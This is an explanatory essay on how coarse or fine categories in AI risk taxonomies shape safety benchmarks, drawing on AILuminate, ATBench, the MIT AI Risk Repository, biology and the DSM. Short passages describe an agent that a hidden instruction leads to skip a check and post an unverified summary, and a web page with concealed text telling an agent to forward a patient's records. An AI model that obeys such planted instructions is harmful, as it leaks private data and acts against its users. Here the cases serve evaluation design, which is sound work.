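# Coarse and fine categories in AI risk taxonomies, and what they do to safety evaluation

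## What a risk taxonomy does in a safety evaluation

A risk taxonomy is an organised list of categories for sorting the risks of AI, the harms it may cause, or the questions used to test it. Developers, standards bodies and regulators use these lists to decide what to test an AI system for and how to report the results. The lists differ mainly in grain, from coarse taxonomies with a few broad categories to fine ones with many narrow ones. Existing schemes have anywhere from four headings to several thousand categories, and a single scheme can be coarse at one level and much finer at another. *AIR-Bench 2024*, a safety test whose categories come from company policies and government rules, has four top-level headings and 314 leaf categories, which are not subdivided further. People disagree about whether such detail improves testing.

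### From a category to a verdict

AILuminate is a convenient example of how a list of categories becomes a grade, because its makers have published most of the steps. It is a benchmark, a standardised test that gives every system the same set of tasks. The nonprofit consortium MLCommons built it for general-purpose chatbots, and *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0.

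The work starts with 12 categories, including violent crimes, privacy, defamation and hate. Each has a written rule about what a chatbot may and may not produce. Under suicide and self-harm, for instance, a response may give information about the subject but may not encourage or enable the act. Contractors then wrote 2,000 test prompts per category, half for a practice set that developers can use and half for a confidential set that MLCommons uses for grading. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something dangerous, and others imitate a user who offers an excuse, such as being an AI safety researcher.

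The chatbot answers each prompt once, with no follow-up, and a panel of language models judges whether the answer violates the rules. Some candidates for that panel were guard models, which are separate classifiers that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Human raters check a small share of the judgements.

The score is the percentage of responses that violate the rules, so 30 bad answers to 1,000 prompts give 3%. MLCommons divides that figure by the score of a reference system, drawn from the best-scoring small models with openly available weights. If the reference scored 1.5%, the ratio is 2, and any ratio from 1.5 up to 3 earns the grade "Fair". Lower ratios earn "Good" or "Very Good", and higher ones earn "Poor". "Excellent" requires a violation rate of 0.1% or less, regardless of the reference score. MLCommons grades each category this way and applies the same calculation to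 all 12,000 responses for the overall grade. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several leading models received "Good" or "Very Good" under standard use, and that safety performance fell for every model tested when the prompts included deliberate attempts to break its defences.

The choice of categories affects the overall score as well as the layout of the results. Each of the twelve categories has the same number of prompts and makes up one twelfth of the score, so defamation counts as much as child sexual exploitation. If MLCommons split hate into two categories and commissioned 1,000 prompts for each, hate would make up two thirteenths of the score, nearly double its present share, without anyone having decided that it matters more.

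The judging step hardly depends on the divisions between categories. Human annotators need only decide whether a response is unacceptable under *any* category. The benchmark then counts each unsafe response against the category of the prompt that produced it. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this can misclassify failures. If a prompt about defamation produces a response that defames nobody but helps with a crime, it still counts as a defamation failure. Category grades therefore have a source of error that the overall grade does not. Both are also affected by the mistakes of the automatic judges, which tend to call safe answers unsafe, and the resulting margin of error can span more than one grade.

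### Hazard, harm and risk

AILuminate's 12 categories are hazards, which safety engineers distinguish from hazardous situations and harms. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) takes its account of these terms from an international standard for machinery. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot surface. Someone within reach of the surface is in a hazardous situation, and a burn is the harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The OECD makes a similar distinction for AI in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), which calls actual harms "incidents" and potential ones "hazards".

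By these definitions, most risk taxonomies are lists of hazards or harms. To turn an entry into a risk, someone must also judge its severity and likelihood. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a language model whose output disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. Khlaaf rates the severity of this hazard "critical", because several people could suffer physical or mental injury, and its likelihood "occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten. Khlaaf objects that collections that try to list every harm leave out both judgements and do not explain how to look for the listed harms in a particular system. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own list, which they did not develop to assess the risk of actual harm. A 3% score means that 3% of a set of deliberately provocative prompts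 got a bad answer, so it is not an estimate of how many users will be harmed.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the probability also depends on how broadly one defines the event. If one conversation in a million leads to harm, the probability is negligible for a single conversation, but the probability of harm in at least one of a million independent conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The paper's example adds up probability over people and time, but the same applies to categories. Fraud of any kind is more probable than romance fraud, so an assessor who ignores everything below some probability threshold could dismiss each narrow category of fraud even though fraud as a whole exceeds the threshold.

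What a category has to do also depends on the kind of document it is in, so one level of detail is unlikely to suit a risk repository, a benchmark and a legal code. A repository collects risks that people have described, so an entry for fraud needs only a description. In a benchmark, the same entry needs prompts, a rule and a judge. In a legal code, it imposes a duty on somebody. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, discussed in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), prohibits certain AI systems that manipulate people in harmful ways, and a company that misreads the boundary of that category may break the law.

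### Fraud as one category, then as five

An invented example shows what changes when categories become finer. A tester writes 100 prompts that ask a chatbot for help with fraud, and the chatbot complies with 10 of them. With a single "fraud" category, the score is 10%. The tester then sorts the same prompts under five headings from *Fraud-R1* (2025), a real benchmark of how well language models withstand fraud and phishing.

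| Category | Prompts | Unsafe responses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent services | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Impersonation | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Phishing | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fake job postings | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Online relationship scams | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| **Fraud as a whole** | **100** | **10** | **10%** |

Splitting means separating cases because they differ in ways that matter. In this example, the split scores show the developer that the chatbot will help with romance scams and very little else. Lumping means merging cases because they are alike enough. The combined score of 10% describes none of the five kinds well, but it is more stable than the leaf scores, since one changed answer moves it by only one percentage point and moves a leaf score by five.

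The five headings also need rules for cases that could fit more than one. *Fraud-R1* files the impersonation of technical support staff under fraudulent services, although impersonation has its own heading. Two raters who did not know this convention could reasonably put the same prompt under different headings, though both would readily label it "fraud".

The same example shows how two measures of coverage differ. Nominal coverage is the share of a taxonomy's categories that have at least one test. Coverage depth is how many tests a category has, and how varied and realistic they are. If all 100 prompts had been about phishing, nominal coverage would be 100% with one category and 20% with five, so the finer list would reveal the gap. The tester could bring nominal coverage back to 100% by writing one prompt for each untested category, but would then know little more than before about how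 the chatbot handles romance scams.

AILuminate's category for nonviolent crimes is coarse. It includes fraud, labour trafficking, arson, drug offences and hacking, which all share the category's 1,000 prompts. A chatbot could earn a good grade for nonviolent crimes and still handle fraud poorly.

### Lumpers and splitters

The terms "lumper" and "splitter" come from nineteenth-century natural history, where botanists disagreed about how many species there were. The *Oxford English Dictionary* credits Charles Darwin with the terms, but Glenn Branch found earlier uses in NCSE's *Whence Lumpers and Splitters?*. The botanist Charles Babington wrote of a "lumper of species" in a paper read in 1840. The earliest writer Branch found who named both habits was the naturalist Edward Newman, who disapproved of both "hair-splitting" and "lumping" in 1845. In 1855, Hewett Watson wrote to Darwin that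 the botanist Joseph Dalton Hooker, a lumper, would reduce the vascular plants to 60,000 species or fewer, while the splitter Alexis Jordan would raise them to 300,000.

Darwin wrote to J. D. Hooker on 1 August 1857, "It is good to have hair-splitters & lumpers." Fine distinctions were useful to Darwin because he was counting the varieties that botanists had marked within each species, and he thought the counts were important evidence that varieties are only small species. Hooker wanted general laws of plant distribution and, according to the historical study *Lumpers and splitters*, thought splitters stood in the way by giving every plant variety many redundant names. They wanted different things from a classification, which largely explains why they preferred different levels of detail.

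### How much belongs under "AI safety"

People disagree about what the term "AI safety" should cover. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for more than a decade that AI could kill everyone, wants separate names for the work of preventing that and the work of making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risks, also wants more precise language and says that people worried about deepfakes should say "deepfakes". Albergotti adds that no single body could do everything that people now call AI safety, and notes that the American agency that protects workers from physical harm does not also cut their employers' carbon emissions or retrain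 workers who lose their jobs.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replies in the same article that the term was always broad and that the narrow use is newer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, make the fullest case for a shared heading. For them, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Bias and catastrophe then lie on one continuum, and people must weigh efforts against either on their merits instead of ruling some out by definition. They also argue that how people define the field influences what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult.

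The border between AI safety and AI ethics may leave some harms neglected. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and 11% of them mentioned harms that affect society directly, against 78% of papers on AI ethics. This contrast is partly circular, because each paper could belong to only one class. Silva defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, while the definition of safety centred on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe, so a paper on racial bias would tend to be classed as ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which also compares the two literatures, finds distinct concerns on the ethics side, such as algorithmic management at work, but also overlaps in the risks and remedies that both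 study.

Fearnley and Habli start from the older engineering sense of safety, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They count both systemic injustice and human extinction as later additions, so the word's history does not settle which of these concerns has the better claim to it.

Test designers can use a taxonomy with several levels to put unfair lending and extinction under one heading and still give each its own prompts, experts and score. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest when people then merge the work or average the results, since a single score for fair lending and human survival would be of little use. The breadth of a heading also guarantees little about what gets tested. AILuminate 1.0, for example, has a category for indiscriminate weapons but none for bias or for humans losing control of an AI system.

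### Two claims that evidence can test

How finely a test should divide its categories is easier to settle than what the field should call itself, which no experiment will decide. The disagreement about how fine the categories should be rests on two claims.

**Finer categories expose failures that broad ones hide.** If this is right, scores for the leaf categories under one broad heading should differ by more than chance, and the differences should reappear with new prompts. If the five kinds of fraud all kept scoring close to 10%, splitting fraud into five categories would have added work but no information.

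**Finer categories make labels, statistics and comparisons worse.** If this is right, inter-rater reliability (how consistently independent raters give the same item the same label) should fall as the number of categories grows. Scores should become less stable when the same number of prompts is divided among more categories. A crosswalk, a table that translates one taxonomy's categories into another's, should become harder to draw up without gaps or forced matches.

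Both claims can hold for the same test, as in the fraud example, so the important questions are how large each effect is and whether more prompts or better-written definitions can reduce the damage.

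## Choosing what to divide risks by, and when to stop dividing

The size of both effects depends on where the boundaries fall. A designer can sort AI risks by who gets hurt, how the system fails, which law applies or what the user asked for, and each choice groups different cases together. Philosophers, psychologists and librarians have studied how to choose categories in general, and biologists and psychiatrists have decades of experience with the consequences of their own classifications.

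### Natural kinds and categories made for a purpose

Some groupings seem to exist whether or not anyone finds them useful. Philosophers call these natural kinds. Gold is an example, since every atom of gold has 79 protons and no other atom does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains that essentialists think each natural kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that is necessary and sufficient for membership. Lawmakers, by contrast, wrote the definition of fraud and can change it.

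The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser account that suits biology better, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. A member may lack any one of these properties. Robins share a song, a diet and a red breast because they breed with each other and inherit similar genes, but a robin with a pale breast is still a robin. Such clusters allow prediction, since what a biologist learns from fifty robins will probably hold for the next fifty. A tester wants categories that allow similar predictions. If a chatbot's answers to fifty phishing prompts predict its answers to the next fifty but not its answers about romance scams, "phishing" is a useful category and "fraud" is too broad.

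Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) object that many kinds used in successful sciences do not fit Boyd's account, which also admits kinds that no science recognises. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), Carl Craver raises an objection that bears more directly on AI, that convention helps decide which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and another begins. Suppose a chatbot writes a phishing email. One engineer blames gaps in the examples that taught it to refuse, and another blames its failure to recognise what the email was for. Both may be right, but each would group this failure with a different set of failures.

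Pragmatists conclude that a classification should be judged by how well it serves the purposes of the people who use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* illustrates essentialism with chemical elements, property clusters with species, and "promiscuous realism" with psychiatric categories. Promiscuous realists think that there are many legitimate ways to sort the same things. AI risks look most like the psychiatric case, so searching for the one correct list is probably futile. People can still check a category against its purpose, because a category made for prediction can predict badly.

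### The basic level

People prefer some levels of detail to others when they name things. They usually call a kitchen chair a "chair", although "furniture" and "kitchen chair" are just as accurate. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues asked people to list the attributes of categories at different levels. They listed few for furniture, many for chair, and hardly any more for kitchen chair. Rosch called the middle level the basic level, and broader categories give much less information than it does, while narrower ones add little.

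The basic level depends on a person's expertise. James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor (1991) found that experts on dogs or birds could list about as many new attributes at the narrower level as at the basic one, though only in their own field. By analogy, "fraud" may be the natural level for most people, while "nonviolent crime" is too broad and the varieties of romance scam interest mainly investigators. This is a guess, because Rosch studied mostly concrete objects. If it is right, a public report should use middle-level names even when specialists write the tests at a finer grain. However, the basic level describes how people categorize things, and a chatbot's failures may divide along quite different lines.

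### Exclusive, exhaustive and finished

The two traditional tests for any list of categories are whether the categories are mutually exclusive, meaning no case belongs in more than one, and exhaustive, meaning every case belongs in at least one.

Mutual exclusivity is hard to achieve, even when a taxonomy aims for it. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) presents more than 66 types of harm and names mutual exclusivity as one of its design goals. Khan and Prithula asked of each category whether removing it would leave some harms that the others could not express, and every category passed. That test can show that each category is needed, but not that the categories are separate. A list of "fruit" and "red things" would also pass, since removing either would leave something out, but a red apple would belong in both. Khan and Prithula's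 taxonomy lists fraud under economic and corporate harm and again under financial harm to individuals, so a scam that empties both a shop's account and its owner's savings fits both entries.

Anyone can make a list exhaustive by adding "other", a residual category for whatever fits nowhere else. Counting the cases that end up there is therefore more useful than checking whether the list is exhaustive.

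Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied working classifications in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), including the International Classification of Diseases and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They describe an ideal system as having consistent principles, exclusive categories and complete coverage, and report that none they examined met that standard. They are especially interested in what people stop noticing once a classification is in place. Cases filed under "other" have no name of their own, so few people count or study them. Much of nurses' work once went largely unrecorded in hospitals, until a group in Iowa drew up a classification of nursing interventions. The new categories made the work visible, but also gave managers a way to monitor it. A finer list of AI risks can have similar side effects, because people pay attention to the risks a report lists separately and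 set targets for them.

Neither test tells a designer when to stop. Robert Nickerson, Upkar Varshney and Jan Muntermann offer an answer in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (2013). The builder first states the taxonomy's purpose and picks a broad characteristic that serves it. The builder then works in rounds, either grouping real examples or deducing categories from theory and looking for examples of them. After each round, the builder checks a list of ending conditions:

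- The builder has examined all the objects, or a representative sample.
- The last round added, merged or split nothing.
- Every category contains at least one object.
- No dimension, category or combination of categories is a duplicate.

The remaining five criteria, which are matters of judgement, are that the taxonomy should be concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. For conciseness, Nickerson and colleagues suggest roughly five to nine dimensions.

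These stopping conditions are better at catching a taxonomy that is unfinished than one that is divided too finely. A builder can always find another difference to justify dividing further, or declare that the last round changed nothing in order to stop. The ban on empty categories is also hard to apply to AI risk. If only past incidents count, the taxonomy must leave out catastrophes that have never happened, but if invented scenarios count too, a builder can fill any category by writing one, so the ban excludes nothing.

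### What biologists learned from splitting

Biologists call dividing species too readily "taxonomic inflation." The zoologist C. Hart Merriam, for example, split North American brown bears into 82 species (Meiri and Mace, 2007, *New Taxonomy and the Origin of Species*). Biologists now put them all in one species, together with the brown bears of Europe and Asia. A later critic remarked that under Merriam's system twin cubs could belong to different species.

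The problem continued after Merriam. Recognised mammal species rose from 4,659 in 1993 to 5,418 in 2005, which Meiri and Mace attribute to biologists promoting known subspecies to species rather than finding new animals. The count depends heavily on the criterion. Some biologists recognise a species when a group shares at least one distinctive inherited trait, and others ask whether it is reproductively isolated from its relatives. *Inferring Time‐to‐Speciation From Hybrid Zone Analysis Informs Assessments of Taxonomic Inflation* (Gippner, Ruthsatz and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the trait criterion produced 48.7% more species than the isolation criterion for the same animals.

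Splitting also changes how serious a threat looks. When taxonomists split a species, each new species has a smaller population and range than the old one, so it seems closer to extinction. Splitting an AI risk can instead make it look less serious, because narrow categories can fall below a probability threshold.

Researchers disagree about how much harm taxonomic inflation does. Meiri and Mace worry that newly split species divert limited money from others. *Taxonomy based on science is necessary for global conservation*, a reply to two other critics of splitting, objects that those critics gave no evidence for such effects. It notes that fish make up 11% of the species protected under the US Endangered Species Act but receive 61% of government funding, so money does not simply follow the number of species. Lumping also has drawbacks. According to *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why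 Does It Matter?*, research that relies on broad species leaves out about half of the world's bird diversity.

Biologists have an independent check on their categories that AI risk assessors mostly lack. Where two groups of animals meet, researchers can measure how far their genes mix. Gippner and colleagues gathered these measurements for 108 pairs of groups. In amphibians, groups that separated less than 2.6 million years ago tended to mix across wide zones, as subspecies do, while those that separated more than 7 million years ago tended to mix across narrow ones, as species do. The researchers therefore recommend re-examining very young "species" and very old groups that biologists still treat as one species.

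A category for leftover risks causes a different problem. Biologists call a group for whatever fits nowhere else a wastebasket taxon. For a long time, the order Insectivora included various small insect-eating mammals. Genetic evidence later showed that some of them, the tenrecs, are more closely related to elephants than to hedgehogs. Anyone who tested a hedgehog and generalised to all "insectivores" could have been wrong about tenrecs, and a tester who generalises from a few items in an "other harms" category could be wrong about the rest for the same reason.

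### What psychiatrists learned from splitting

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, is a closer precedent, because its categories must serve treatment, research and insurance. Its third edition, published in 1980, introduced symptom checklists so that different psychiatrists would reach the same diagnosis, and the number of categories grew into the hundreds. *How research on the meta-structure of psychopathology aids in understanding biological correlates* contrasts this fine division with the experience of clinicians, whose patients typically either meet the criteria for several disorders or have symptoms that match none.

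Psychiatrists call the first problem comorbidity. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* reports that around 45% of diagnosed patients meet the criteria for more than one DSM disorder. Some of them have two separate problems, but the psychiatrist Michael First considers most psychiatric comorbidity "artifactual", a by-product of dividing disorders into many narrow ones. *Psychiatric comorbidity* (Nordgaard, Nielsen and colleagues, 2023) describes a man with schizophrenia who was also diagnosed with ADHD because he was restless and could not concentrate, although schizophrenia can cause both symptoms. The extra diagnosis matters because ADHD drugs may worsen psychosis in people with schizophrenia.

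Nordgaard and colleagues also report that the word "comorbid" appears nowhere in the third edition of the DSM and more than 600 times in the fifth. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, since psychiatrists only adopted the term in the 1980s. Their point about rules of precedence is better evidence. Under the World Health Organization's classification, doctors should not add a diagnosis for symptoms that the main disorder already explains, but researchers ignored such rules in two large studies that found widespread comorbidity. Some of the overlap therefore came from how people applied the categories.

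The problem with residual categories is clearest in eating disorders. The DSM's fourth edition had two specific diagnoses, anorexia nervosa and bulimia nervosa, plus "eating disorder not otherwise specified". Fairburn and Bohn (2005), in *Eating disorder NOS (EDNOS)*, combined four samples with 675 adult outpatients and found that 60% had the residual diagnosis. These patients were about as ill as the others, but nobody had studied how to treat them, except for a small subgroup with binge eating disorder.

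Too many categories cannot explain this, because there were only two. The entry requirements were narrow, and many patients combined features of both disorders in ways that matched neither. When Fairburn and Bohn relaxed the requirements, the residual group shrank only modestly. In the short term they wanted to split off a new "mixed" category, and in the long term to lump all cases into a single diagnosis of "eating disorder". The fifth edition made binge eating disorder a diagnosis of its own. In a small sample of people with obesity, *Do DSM-5 Eating Disorder Criteria Overpathologize Normative Eating Patterns* reports that the residual share of eating disorder cases was 93% under the old rules and still 66% under the new ones.

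Narrow categories are not necessarily uniform, either. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* cites a 1990 review that found 93 ways to meet the criteria for borderline personality disorder. The review also noted that two patients could both have schizotypal personality disorder without meeting any of the same criteria.

### Where the comparison with AI risk fails

A clinic has to deal with whoever comes in, so a large residual category is evidence that its diagnoses fit patients badly. Benchmark designers usually write prompts to fit their categories, so their residual category can be empty simply because nobody wrote a prompt that belonged in it. Similarly, if every prompt carries one label, the measured overlap between categories, which psychiatry calls comorbidity, is zero by design. To use either warning sign, a tester would have to apply the categories to material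 that other people produced, such as incident reports or real conversations.

AI risks also have no counterpart to interbreeding, which biologists use to tell species apart. Psychiatrists have looked for a "zone of rarity", a gap between related disorders where few patients fall, but *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* reports that attempts to find one failed. AI testers could look for similar gaps in how a model fails. But developers retrain models, often against published categories, so unlike a gap between species, a gap in one version of a model may be gone in the next.

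Finally, some boundaries between AI risks are based on law or values and would remain even if the underlying failures were identical. For example, two kinds of prohibited content may need separate entries because two regulators want separate reports. The precedents from biology and psychiatry are therefore more useful for understanding how a classification goes wrong than for deciding which categories a risk taxonomy should have.

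### Overlap from mixed bases of division

Many overlaps arise because a single list divides risks by several criteria at once. MM-SafetyBench, a test for AI models that take both images and text, has 13 scenarios. Kim, An and colleagues (2026), in *KSAFE-MM*, a Korean benchmark that reuses some of its material, complain that Economic Harm and Fraud both cover financial damage, and that Physical Harm and Illegal Activity both cover violence. In each pair, the first scenario is defined by the harm that results and the second by the conduct that causes it, so one case can fit both.

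| Scenario | What defines it | New category or categories |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal Activity | Legal status | Illegal or Unethical |
| Fraud | Method | Illegal or Unethical |
| Economic Harm | Consequence | Illegal or Unethical; Sensitive Uses |
| Physical Harm | Consequence | Violence; Self-harm; Weaponization |
| Malware Generation | Thing produced | Weaponization |
| Health Consultation | Subject of advice | Sensitive Uses |

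A fraud is illegal, uses deception and costs somebody money, so it fits three of these scenarios even if each is precisely defined. The DSM's chapters have the same flaw. Cooper points out in *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM)* that one chapter groups conditions that appear early in life, another those with similar symptoms, and a third those with similar causes.

Kim and colleagues say their 11 categories eliminate the overlap because they sort risks by how harm arises. Their criticism of the old list is sound, but it partly applies to the new one too. "Illegal or Unethical" is still defined by legal and moral status, and much of what belongs under privacy, copyright or weapons is also illegal. The category also includes all of three old scenarios and part of a fourth, which makes it something of a catch-all. On the part of the test adapted from MM-SafetyBench,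 OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave harmful answers to none of the weaponization prompts and to 28.7% of the "Illegal or Unethical" ones. From that figure alone, a developer cannot tell whether the harmful answers involve fraud, government decisions or something else.

### Trees and facets

A tree sorts each case by one question at a time, and every later question applies only within its branch. Khan and Prithula's tree begins by separating harm to individuals from harm to everything else, so fraud has to appear twice. A faceted scheme applies each question, called a facet, independently of the others and combines the answers. "Fraud" can then appear once under type of harm, and "individual" or "company" once under victim. The librarian S. R. Ranganathan developed the idea in the 1930s for books whose subjects would not fit on a single branch. MIT's causal taxonomy of AI risks uses facets to record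 who or what causes a harm, whether it is intentional, and when it occurs.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a safety benchmark that tests how well models can spot and diagnose what went wrong in records of AI agents at work. Each of its 1,000 synthetic records contains the user's requests, the agent's actions and the responses of the software tools it used. The 497 unsafe records each have one label for each of three facets: the source of the risk (8 options), how the agent failed (14) and the resulting harm (10). In one example, a hidden instruction leads an agent to skip a check and post an unverified summary to a chat channel.

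The three facets have 8 + 14 + 10 = 32 labels, which can be combined in 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 ways. A tree with a leaf for each combination would be unmanageable, but three short lists are easy to read and still allow precise descriptions.

However, a taxonomy can describe a combination of labels precisely even if the benchmark has no example of it. With one combination per unsafe record, 497 records can fill at most 497 of the 1,120 combinations, so at least 623 are empty. Some should be empty because their labels are incompatible. For instance, one source of risk is a tool that does something malicious when the agent runs it, while five of the failure types cover harmful text that the agent produces without using any tool. Read literally, the definitions rule out all 50 combinations of that source with those failures and the ten harms. Other empty combinations are far-fetched, and some may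 be dangerous ones that nobody has tried. The count does not distinguish between these cases. Nickerson and colleagues' ban on empty categories is more sensible here, since it applies to the 32 labels and not to their combinations. If the unsafe records were spread evenly, each harm would have about 50 examples and each type of failure about 35, but each combination would average fewer than one. ATBench can therefore support statements about privacy harm or about hidden instructions far better than statements about a particular combination.

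Li and colleagues call their facets orthogonal, meaning that each answers a separate question. The answers are still related, because an agent that discloses confidential information will usually cause privacy harm. The categories within a facet can also be unclear. Human annotators matched the benchmark's labels for type of failure only 67.3% of the time, against 84.7% for the other two facets. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 73.7% of all records as safe or unsafe but named the right type of failure in only 13.5% of the unsafe ones. The taxonomy also still has a residual category inside "functional and opportunity harm", whose definition ends with flawed conclusions "not captured by other harm categories".

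Psychiatry may be returning to facets. In the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), a committee proposes assessing four things: the patient's circumstances, biological factors, diagnoses at different levels of specificity, and symptoms that occur across many conditions. Psychiatric Times' *Is a New DSM Necessary, and How Should It Look?* notes that these resemble the separate axes of the DSM's fourth edition, which the fifth dropped. Comorbidity was common under those axes too. Facets keep different kinds of question separate, but they don't help when a single facet has too many narrow categories.

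### A rule for splitting

The DSM's fifth edition separated hoarding from obsessive-compulsive disorder because, according to Cooper, the two conditions feel different to patients, seem to respond differently to drugs and progress differently with age. A similar standard works for AI risks. A category is worth splitting when its parts differ in cause, test method, severity or remedy, and that difference would change what somebody does.

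The second condition keeps the rule from dividing risks too finely. Phishing emails that imitate a bank and those that imitate a parcel company differ in wording, but a tester would write similar prompts for both and a developer would fix them in the same way, so they belong in one category. "Weaponization" in KSAFE-MM covers firearms, cyberattacks and biological weapons. These should be separate categories because they need different experts to write the tests, and a failure rate that is tolerable for one may be unacceptable for another. The rule is a judgement based on what went wrong elsewhere, and no experiment has established it.

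An invented case shows where it strains. An AI agent sends a patient's medical records to a stranger, and it can happen in three ways:

- **Malicious request.** The user has no right to the records and asks for them.
- **Hidden instruction.** A web page that the agent reads contains concealed text telling it to forward them.
- **Outdated address.** The agent finds an old email address in a directory and does not check it.

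All three cases are equally severe, because the same records reach the same stranger. They have different causes and need different tests. The malicious request needs only a prompt, the hidden instruction needs a doctored web page, and the outdated address needs a directory with a mistake in it. That makes three categories by cause or test method, but only two by remedy. If the agent had to ask its user to confirm the recipient, an honest user could catch both the hidden instruction and the outdated address, but a malicious user would confirm.

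The rule supports a three-way split, since one relevant difference is enough. A tester who merged the hidden instruction with the outdated address could fill the category with outdated addresses and never find out whether the agent obeys hidden instructions. But a difference that recurs across many categories should become a facet, rather than a set of new categories under privacy harm. The same three causes can also lead an agent to lose money or damage a computer system, and dividing every harm in ATBench by every source of risk would turn 18 labels into 80. With cause as a facet, the tester can keep one category for privacy harm, test each cause separately, and still report how often the agent leaked records overall.

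## Choosing a reference list: coarse and fine risk repositories

An evaluator who needs a list of risks can usually adapt a published one, but will inherit its level of detail. Two attempts at a common reference differ greatly in how finely they divide risks. The AI Risk Repository, maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, sorts the contents of dozens of earlier lists into 24 subdomains. AIR 2024, the taxonomy behind AIR-Bench 2024, has 314 leaf categories.

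### How the MIT repository came about

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The researchers searched academic databases, followed citations in both directions and asked experts what they had missed. They accepted only documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks, which ruled out lists confined to one industry, country or kind of risk. The five kinds of fraud in Fraud-R1, for example, would have been too narrow. An evaluator who wants the finest available division of a particular risk will therefore often have to look elsewhere.

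The total of 1,725 is larger than the number of separate risks because it includes both general headings, such as "privacy risks", and subheadings, such as one about leaking sensitive information. It also includes similar entries from different documents. Two of the source documents, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, cover exactly the same 13 subdomains.

Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They picked a published taxonomy that roughly suited their purpose, tried to file a sample of entries in it, and looked at what did not fit. They then added, merged or redefined categories and tried again with more entries, until everything relevant had a place. This is faster than building a taxonomy from nothing, but they acknowledge that the first taxonomy influences how they see all later entries.

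*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024; updated 2025) started from Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks, which had six areas and 20 subcategories. An earlier version of the paper includes a log of the changes to that taxonomy. The first 100 entries included technical failures, attacks on AI systems and failures of regulation that did not fit Weidinger's scheme, so the next draft added a seventh domain and several subdomains. Late in the process, the researchers separated AI systems that pursue their own goals from AI systems that have dangerous capabilities. That split is easy to defend, because testing what a model can do differs from testing what it tends to do.

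| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks in the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 15% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 12% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 4% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% |

There is no "other" domain. In the 2026 version, 219 of the 1,725 entries (13%) have no domain because they gave too little detail or did not fit the researchers' definition of a risk.

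### Why it has two taxonomies

The seven domains describe hazards and harms, but many of the source documents explained how or why AI might become dangerous. An entry such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" gives a cause but no particular harm, so it does not fit in a list of harms. Slattery and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of list but gave up because neither could be translated into the other.

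They built a second, causal taxonomy instead, starting from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 classification of the ways AI could become dangerous. It has three facets:

- **Entity:** a human, an AI system, or other.
- **Intent:** intentional, unintentional, or other.
- **Timing:** before deployment, after deployment, or other.

An evaluator can combine these with the domains. In the 2025 version, 14% of the entries about loss of privacy described something intentional and 53% described something unintentional. The intentional ones need tests in which someone tries to extract personal data, and the unintentional ones need tests of ordinary use.

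The causal facets have large residual categories, though. In the 2026 version, 21% of entries are classed as "Other" under entity. In the 2025 version, 31% were classed as "Other" under intent and 25% under timing. Under entity, "Other" combines a real kind of cause, interaction between people and AI, with entries whose wording was unclear. Anyone studying interaction would have to read every entry in the category to find the relevant ones.

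The labels also depend on a document's wording. If it says "the model generates" biased text, the reviewer records AI as the cause, even if the writers blame the developers. A single reviewer assigned each label. The finding that documents attribute 42% of risks to AI and 38% to humans is therefore better evidence of how people describe risks than of what causes harm.

### What the coverage figures measure

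Slattery and colleagues also counted how many of their subdomains each source document mentions. In the 2025 version, the average was 8 of 24 and the highest was 19. In the 2026 version, which includes nine more documents, the average is still 8 and the highest is 20.

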